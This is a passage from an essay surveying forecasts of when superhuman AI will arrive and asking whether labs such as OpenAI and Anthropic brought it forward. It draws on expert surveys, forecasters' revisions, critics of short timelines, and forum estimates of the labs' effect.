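These people answered with some care. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's early surveys. But the wording of the questions may matter here too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute in which asking the question differently changed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

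The AI Futures Project, whose simulation of waiting periods gave delays of days to months, expects much earlier dates and has moved them both later and earlier. In February 2026 the group judged that AI had progressed about two-thirds as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April its members were moving their dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) changed his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a lab would rather keep than all its human programmers, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

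In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicted the date of that milestone in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

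On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before had surprised them.

Other forecasters have shifted their dates back and forth in much the same way. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) tracked the forecasts of several well-known people and found that nearly everyone who changed a date during 2025, including Amodei, made it later, while everyone who changed one between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

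Scott Alexander's estimates fall between those of these forecasters and the expert panel. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge work at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He sees an even chance that AI smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields will follow within four years. His estimates leave at least a one in four chance that superhuman AI is about twenty or more years away.

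Recent results support the forecasters who expect superhuman AI sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to eighteen months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, and found that their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. But forecasters who are right about next year's test scores may still be wrong about 2045, and nobody can check the longer forecasts yet.

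### What AI can do and who still expects decades

AI has already done some things that researchers expected to take until the middle of the century. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

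In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, as it recalls in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The more hopeful panellists often cited a statement by DeepMind's chief executive that his lab and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. The doubters mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as company talk.

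AI is still not superhuman, and people led about three-quarters of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. AI can also be surprisingly poor at simple commercial jobs. Observer describes weak results from a trial in which people bought Walmart goods through ChatGPT. Around the same time, the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

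The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superhuman AI is a long way off, if it is possible at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build it, that it would take many key innovations, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. One reader replied that the best models scored under 2% on a hard test of non-verbal reasoning early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September.

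Newport is probably right that making models bigger won't be enough to reach superhuman AI, but the labs are also improving their methods, which Kaplan says have produced most of the recent gains. Newport also dismisses the idea that AI could find the missing innovations by itself as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. That reply was stronger before AI began to speed up research at Anthropic. The remaining innovations may still be of a kind AI can't find, and nobody can know in advance how many there are.

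Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, gave a more detailed argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected AI that could do any remote job in about 2045. He argued that models still lacked many of the skills such jobs need, that each big advance had taken far more compute than the last, and that the world can't keep increasing compute at the same rate. He also doubted that AI researchers could speed up AI progress much without more compute for their experiments.

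The argument about compute has held up better than the argument about missing skills. Tadepalli calculates that much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from extra research compute, and the top labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips for long. Alexander, who expects AGI much sooner, also lists a compute shortage around 2028 as something that could prove him wrong. But if METR is even roughly right, AI is already providing a useful speed-up, years before Erdil's date.

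Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and hospitals and banks are slow to trust one that makes mistakes. The Walmart trial fits this well. But their argument is mainly about how quickly people will use AI, and a lab could build superhuman AI long before most companies had adopted the previous generation, which Alexander thinks is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at tasks such as predicting world events. If they are right, superhuman AI itself would take longer to arrive.

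Superhuman AI could therefore still be decades away, and in spring 2026 the expert panel considered this more likely than not. But the panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR reported on Anthropic, and experts' recent forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016 people could simply assume that superhuman AI was decades away. As of December 2026 that looks less likely than not, and anyone who relies on it has to explain what will stop or greatly slow current progress.

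### Do shorter forecasts show that labs sped AI up?

In 2016 researchers expected machines to match people at everything by 2061, and many forecasters now name dates in the 2030s or sooner. This change could mean that OpenAI and its rivals have brought the arrival of superhuman AI forward by decades, or that it was always due in the 2030s and researchers in 2016 were wrong.

The 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys must have come mostly from researchers changing their minds. If AI really had been due in 2060 and the field's yearly effort was growing by 35% a year (a continuous rate of 0.30), bringing the date forward to 2047 would have required growth to jump to about 59% a year (0.46) in 2023 and stay there. Chip purchases did surge in 2023, but corporate investment in AI fell, and the growth in chip purchases soon slowed. Much more plausibly, ChatGPT showed researchers that AI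 was further along than they had thought.

The forecasts of 2025 don't fit the idea that dates follow the labs' efforts either. Companies invested more in AI that year than ever before, yet most of the forecasters FutureSearch followed moved their dates later because they had expected even faster progress.

Kokotajlo's reasons for revising his forecast in April 2026 show how different causes can mix in a single revision. He had thought AI would need to finish tasks that take a person three years before a lab would choose it over its programmers. After seeing one of Anthropic's new models, he cut this to one year, which brought his forecast date closer without anything in the world speeding up. He also decided that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, partly because METR had changed how it measures them.

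The November forecast is different because it was made in response to a measured rise in the speed of progress at one lab. It is good evidence that progress has sped up. But METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and any lab with good enough models might get that help. The forecast doesn't show when the same acceleration would have come without Anthropic or OpenAI.

Old forecasts would be much more useful if they had predicted effort as well as dates. A forecaster in 2016 could have estimated how much compute and research AI would need to do a programmer's job, and when the field would have supplied that much. If AI reached the goal early because the field had supplied all of it early, somebody sped up progress. If AI needed far less than expected, the goal was nearer than the forecaster thought. The surveys in the table collected predictions of dates but not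 of the effort behind them.

Even a proven speed-up in the field's growth could have come from cheaper chips, Google or many other causes. To attribute part of it to OpenAI, historians would need to know what other companies were planning before those companies saw OpenAI's results. Google's budgets and research plans from 2019 to 2022 would help more than OpenAI's published emails.

### Guesses at the size of the effect

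In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate how much less progress AI would have made if only half as much researcher effort had gone into it over the previous decade. The median answer was 25% less. For half as much funding, it was 35% less.

If progress had been steady, a 25% loss would have left the field two and a half years behind after ten years. The growth model gives a similar delay, 2.3 years, for losing half the field. If the same pattern held for smaller losses, removing 5% of the researchers would have delayed the field by about two and a half months over the decade, and removing 5% of the funding by nearly four months.

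These figures cover only the share effect, because the question held everyone else's effort fixed. They may also be inaccurate. When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023, so many people answered that halving an input would have prevented all of the progress or none of it that the researchers suspected some had misunderstood the question.

In a 2023 forum debate, one participant estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. He argued that hardly anyone else was near OpenAI's level, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have spent longer on ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also argued that each new feature from one company then pushed the other to respond. He expected the speedup to grow, because earlier products brought in money and talent sooner.

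His opponent doubted that releasing a product a few months early would bring *transformative AI* a few months early. Research would have continued if ChatGPT had been released later, and the companies that mattered already had enough money to work at full speed. If investors were responding to how good AI was, GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much without ChatGPT before it. Governments would also have noticed AI later, so a delay might have left less time for regulation.

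The opponent had the stronger argument about whether the gain would accumulate, because it would increase only if the field kept growing faster afterwards, and releasing a chatbot in a hurry doesn't guarantee that. But he had less reason to assume that GPT-4's release date would have been the same without Anthropic, since that was part of the dispute.

Another debate that year was about everyone who had worried early about superhuman AI. One participant believed that these people had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had greatly affected when superhuman AI would arrive. When someone asked whether he meant something like 6 to 48 months or more than a decade, he gave more than a decade about a 3% chance. Another person guessed five years and was very angry about it. Someone else had thought people were talking about 10 to 40 years.

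The person who asked the question gave the most careful reasoning. He argued that labs that openly wanted to build AGI had made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which might otherwise have looked silly. He was willing to suppose that this had given the world a ten-year head start. But demand from video games would still have funded better graphics chips, and sooner or later somebody, perhaps a hobbyist like him, would have shown investors what large models could do. Progress would then have been very fast because the chips would already have existed. He expected a world without these labs to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

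He also said he would change his mind if progress had depended on a long series of ideas, each of which needed the one before, because the other world then couldn't have caught up so quickly. He thought it had depended more on hardware and on trying things at random. Kaplan's more recent account, in which better methods explain most of the progress, is some evidence against this view and makes a longer delay more plausible.

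It's hard to put much weight on any of these numbers. People who knew roughly the same history gave answers from a few months to decades, nobody can ever check who was right, and some of them had friends at the labs or felt partly responsible. The estimate of three to five months is less precise than it sounds, because its author offered it as a vague guess. Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early is better evidence because he showed how he got it, though it depends on weights he had to choose. The forum guesses are more useful for their reasons than for their numbers, especially the disagreement about whether the field could have caught up. The larger guesses also cover three labs and the people who inspired them, so OpenAI's part must be smaller.

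One writer on another forum went further and imagined a history in which nobody had worried about superhuman AI and none of the three labs existed. Companies such as Google and Microsoft still develop language models, but they treat them as dull office software and don't make them much bigger for years. Around 2026 they discover how much making the models bigger helps. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on training with much better chips than our world had in 2024 and have mostly caught up with the *AI 2027* scenario, but hardly anyone has done any safety research.

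The writer says that a story isn't evidence, but this one shows what would have to be true for the labs to have made almost no difference to the date superhuman AI arrived. In the story, chipmakers can suddenly produce enough chips because regulators had pushed ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, into licensing its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. That never happened in our world, where years of demand from AI companies helped pay for the extra chip production. Without the licences, the companies in the story might have had to wait years for their chips, and superhuman AI would have come later.
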